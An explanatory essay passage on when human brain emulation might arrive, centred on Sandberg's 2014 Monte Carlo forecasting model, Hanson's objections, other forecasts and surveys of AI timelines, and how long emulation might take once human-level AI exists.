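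Much faster emulations remain possible in principle, and a long wait for the biology would give engineers time to build better machines. Those machines would need faster links and memory as well as cheaper FLOP/s, since cheap chips alone would mostly provide more emulations at the same speed. Bostrom's example changes only the speed of a human mind, but increasing that speed is a separate engineering problem. The limit comes from updating 86 billion neurons every tenth of a millisecond, so it does not apply to AI systems that work in other ways, such as language models, which already write many times faster than people.

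## Sandberg's forecasting model and other dates for brain emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when human brain emulation might arrive. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures this way. In a fifth of them, nobody ever emulates a human brain, and in the rest, the median arrival date is 2064.

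### How the model works

In Sandberg's forecast, emulating a human brain requires enough computing power, a project with enough money to buy it, technology that can scan a whole brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

The first two conditions together give a hardware date. For each future, Sandberg picks a level of detail at random from the 2008 roadmap's list, usually at or near detailed electrophysiology. This gives the computing power C that an emulation needs to run in real time. He picks a budget B between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. He also needs M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, and gets it by fitting an S-shaped curve to Koh and Magee's historical data. He refits the curve each time to a random resampling of the data, so some futures have much better computers than others.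 The hardware is ready in the first year when

M(t) × B ≥ C

Different choices of B and C can move this date by decades. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a project with $1 billion can afford the hardware about 20 years before a project with $1 million. An emulation at the level of electrophysiology needs 10,000 times as much computing power as a network of simple spiking neurons, which delays the date by about 27 years.

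For the other two conditions, Sandberg assumes that large-scale work on scanning starts at some point in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, because he compares it to the effort to sequence the human genome. The neuroscience starts at the same time, but he gives it a standard deviation of 30 years, since he finds it the hardest part to estimate. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

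T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For example, if research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, the neuroscience takes 35, and affordable computers exist by 2050, then emulation arrives in 2065. A better scanner in 2032 would not bring that date forward.

### A median that leaves out the failures

Among the futures in which emulation arrives, a quarter have it by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 per cent have it before 2040. In the 20 per cent of futures without emulation, computing power levels off before any project can afford enough of it. The chance of emulation by 2064 is therefore

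0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only in the early 2070s.

Earlier versions of the model used computing data from the economist William Nordhaus, and Sandberg also tried steady exponential growth in place of the S-shaped curve:

| Computing data | Futures without emulation | Median date among the rest | Middle half of dates | Chance by the median date, counting all futures | Last obstacle |
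|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 40% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Nordhaus | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 25% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential growth | None, in the long run | 2115 | 2101–2129 | 50% | Usually hardware |

Nordhaus's data give an earlier median date for the futures in which emulation arrives, so they look more optimistic if only the medians are compared. But they also give a lower chance that it arrives at all. Emulation arrives by 2059 in only a quarter of all futures, and the chance never reaches 50 per cent.

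Even 40 per cent is probably too high as an overall estimate, because Sandberg assumes that emulation is possible in principle. It would never arrive if brains weren't computable, for instance, or if no scan could capture what matters. He thinks nobody can estimate the chance that emulation is possible, but if it were 80 per cent, the chance of having it by 2064 would fall from 40 to 32 per cent.

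In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also wrongly attribute the estimate of about a 50 per cent chance by 2064 to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. It comes from Sandberg's 2014 model and assumes that emulation arrives at all. This error makes one person's estimate look like the conclusion of a workshop. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which researchers then checked and revised.

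### Hanson's objection to the cost floor

Hanson welcomed the model but objected to the S-shaped curve, which makes the cost of computing fall to a floor and stay there forever. In the version he read, costs came close to the floor by about 2040. He could believe that progress would slow, but not that it would stop for good while computers still cost far more to run than brains, which he thinks are far from the best possible design. Sandberg also caps the budget at $1 billion, which Hanson took to imply an end to economic growth. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, a project with the same share of it would have seven times as much money after a century.

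Sandberg's exponential version removes the floor and has a median 51 years later. The exponential curve follows the slow long-term trend in computing and misses the faster growth after 2000, so affordable hardware takes longer to appear, although it always appears eventually. Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that 20 per cent of futures never reach emulation, but not a reason to think 2064 is too late. A curve with fast growth and no floor would give earlier dates. As Sandberg points out, those dates would depend more on scanning and neuroscience, which are harder to predict than computers.

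### The inputs twelve years later

Sandberg says that readers should treat the predictions with great caution, because the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses". Some of these guesses look doubtful now. The model's budget covers only computers, so scanning is in effect free, although most estimates for a human scan run to tens of billions of dollars or more. This may be one reason why scanning is so rarely the last obstacle. Sandberg also counts only processing power, assuming that computers will have enough memory many years before they are fast enough. More recent estimates suggest that memory could determine how many chips an emulation needs.

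Hardware may be the last obstacle less often than Sandberg thought. *Press & Media*, from MxSchons GmbH, the company that coordinated the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives as its main finding that the field lacks data rather than hardware or algorithms. This finding concerns today's models, most of which are of small animals, but some evidence suggests it also applies to humans. A 2026 blog post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that a human emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips, though its author relied heavily on Claude for the calculations. At $2 an hour each, renting the chips for a year would cost about $350 million, which is within Sandberg's range of budgets. If the level of detail assumed in that estimate is enough, a rich project could afford the hardware now, and the last obstacle will be either scanning or neuroscience.

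### Overshoot

When neuroscience comes last, computers continue to improve while everyone waits for it. Sandberg uses "overshoot" for the number of emulations that $1 million can run when emulation first becomes possible. He chose $1 million because an emulation at that price would be roughly competitive with a human worker. If emulation arrives in year T,

overshoot = M(T) × $1 million / C

When hardware comes last, M(T) × B equals C, so the overshoot is $1 million divided by the project's budget. Budgets run from $1 million to $1 billion, so the overshoot ranges from 1 down to 0.001. Emulations would be rare at first, and their number would grow only as computers became cheaper.

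The overshoot can be far larger when the hardware is ready early. Suppose a project with $1 billion could afford the computers for one emulation in 2026, but the neuroscience took until 2060. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it would double 17 times in between. The same $1 billion would then buy enough computing power to run about 131,000 emulations at once, and $1 million would buy enough for 131.

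An overshoot below 1,000 is the most common result when scanning or neuroscience comes last, but a quarter of the results exceed several billion and a tenth exceed 10¹⁶. These extremes occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computers have become extremely cheap. Sandberg is unsure how plausible they are, and his figures are a reason to doubt them. At the top of his 90 per cent range for the year 2100, a dollar buys 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second. He cites a physical limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer that stores each bit in a single atom. A dollar would therefore have to buy three billion tonnes of such computers.

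The owner of this computing power could also use it to run fewer emulations at higher speeds, up to the point where a brain's calculations can't be divided any further. The links between present chips limit an emulation to about 100 times real time, so a 10,000-fold overshoot would be more likely to produce 10,000 emulations at ordinary speed than one at 10,000 times that speed.

Like Hanson, Sandberg expects plenty of warning if hardware is the last requirement to be met, because researchers will already have emulated smaller animals. Both expect little warning if neuroscience comes last. A breakthrough could follow decades in which the field seemed to be making no progress and few people thought it worth watching. The forty years since biologists mapped the worm's wiring show how long such a period can last. If scanning comes last, a few scanned people might be copied into a very large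 number of emulations.

In most of the futures in Sandberg's model, the first emulation uses much more energy than a human brain, and in some it uses more than the world's current electricity production. The model ignores the cost of energy when estimating arrival dates, so the earliest dates may be too early in futures where hardware is the last requirement to be met.

### Other forecasts

Earlier predictions about brain simulation give some reason for caution. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised in a 2009 lecture that a computer simulation of a human brain would exist within ten years. The later Fudan simulation had the right number of neurons, but its wiring was largely random.

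Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, thought emulation would most likely arrive by 2063. That date is the end of the 50-year period they had chosen to study, so it gives little support to Sandberg's median. They thought the outcome depended most on whether engineers could make tiny probes to record neurons inside a living brain, and on whether the people developing emulation cooperated or competed.

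*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes more specific dates from Schons. If researchers first succeed in emulating a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, so his range extends almost to 2100.

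Figures from Schons's essay for Asimov Press allow a rough check. In the 1980s, researchers could record about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. They can now record a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings. Schons puts the rate needed for a whole mouse brain at 14 billion readings a second, and for a human brain at 17.2 trillion. If recording kept improving at the same pace, it would reach the mouse's rate in about 2050 and the human's in about 2080. Even these dates may be optimistic, because light can't reach neurons deep in a large brain. Schons's earlier dates depend on his proposal to predict activity from structure.

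The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) similarly forecasts that human emulation is probably a few decades away, and that emulations of fruit flies and young zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years. This estimate is not independent of the 2025 report, which the institute's Anton Arkhipov wrote with Schons and three others. That report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), notes that everyone who works specifically on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room. It also lists questions that researchers must answer before moving on to mammals, including which structures are essential and how much a model improves with more data. The answers could change the cost of a human emulation enormously, so it is hard to be more precise than "a few decades".

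Forecasters may also mean different things by "emulation". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that most dates, including Schons's, are for a model that runs for a few seconds with fixed synapses and doesn't preserve any one person's character. Slight errors in how an emulation's synapses change could alter its moods and habits of learning while leaving it recognisable, as long-term drug use can do to a person. An emulation that could study for years, as Bostrom's does, would presumably arrive later than one that could only answer a question.

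### Why most forecasters expect other AI first

When Sandberg built his model, experts already expected human-level AI to arrive well before his date for emulation. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom began in about 2012, now online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Across all the futures in Sandberg's model, emulation has about a 2 per cent chance by then.

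Forecast dates for AI have since moved closer. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues report that the latest large survey of experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. A survey only a year before had given 2060. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s. Schons gives a date close to 2047 for a human emulation, but his is an optimistic estimate, while the survey's is a median.

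In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median probabilities were 50 per cent for a machine-learning system, 15 per cent for a brain simulation, 10 per cent for something else and 20 per cent for no system ever having it. The experts also put the probability that a brain simulation could have experience in principle at 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a machine-learning system, so they seem to have given brain simulation a low chance of being first mainly because they expect it to come late. The 15 per cent is not an estimate of whether emulation will ever happen, because someone could still emulate a human brain in 2060 even if a language model had become conscious in 2035.

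One reason to expect other AI before brain emulation is that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Another is that a new AI model doesn't have to match any particular brain. Developers can test it by giving it tasks, while someone emulating a brain also has to show that the emulation works for the right reasons. Bostrom warned that partial progress towards emulation may also help AI developers before anyone completes an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anything from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would have this effect.

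Emulation could still come first if progress in AI stalled for decades or governments stopped it. Some of Caviola and Saad's experts thought this would require a coordinated ban on human-level machine learning. Funding on the scale of AI's would also help, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers such funding unlikely before human-level AI arrives.

### How long emulation would take after human-level AI

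If human-level AI does come first, it could bring emulation forward by decades. Let T₀ be the date when people would achieve emulation without such help, T_AI the date of human-level AI, and L the time the AI then needs. Emulation arrives at

T = min(T₀, T_AI + L)

Sandberg's model estimates only T₀. If human-level AI arrived in 2035 and L were five years, emulation would arrive in 2040, at the very early end of his range. The date of emulation would then depend mostly on when human-level AI arrived.

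Much of the work would still be physical, however fast the AI could think. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the minimum wait even with superintelligent AI:

- **Learning how neurons respond and change: 3 to 12 months.** Researchers would grow neurons in dishes, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. Two batches might be enough if molecular simulations could replace most of the experiments, but otherwise they would need three or four.
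- **Testing the method on a mouse: 2 to 4 months.** They would scan at least one mouse, emulate its brain and compare the emulation's behaviour with the animal's. Any serious mistake would mean starting the test again.
- **Scanning and reconstructing a human brain: 2 to 4 months.** Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines are available.

Each step depends on the one before, so their times add up to between 7 and 20 months, and the post's author concludes that emulation would take at least about a year. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody has yet built, and a factory would have to make them while biologists were still finding out what to scan for. Nobody knows how many experiments on neurons would be needed. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion.

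A wait of several years seems more realistic, especially if the AI is only at human level. Schons doubts that AI's help with individual steps would multiply across the whole project, because the project has dozens of interdependent steps and many ways to fail. A careful team would want to watch an emulated mouse learn for months before scanning a person, and might test the method on monkeys first. The AI's owners would also need a reason to pay for the project. By the post's estimate, an emulation would cost orders of magnitude more than AI for the same thinking, so anyone who only wanted more or faster thinking would buy more AI instead.
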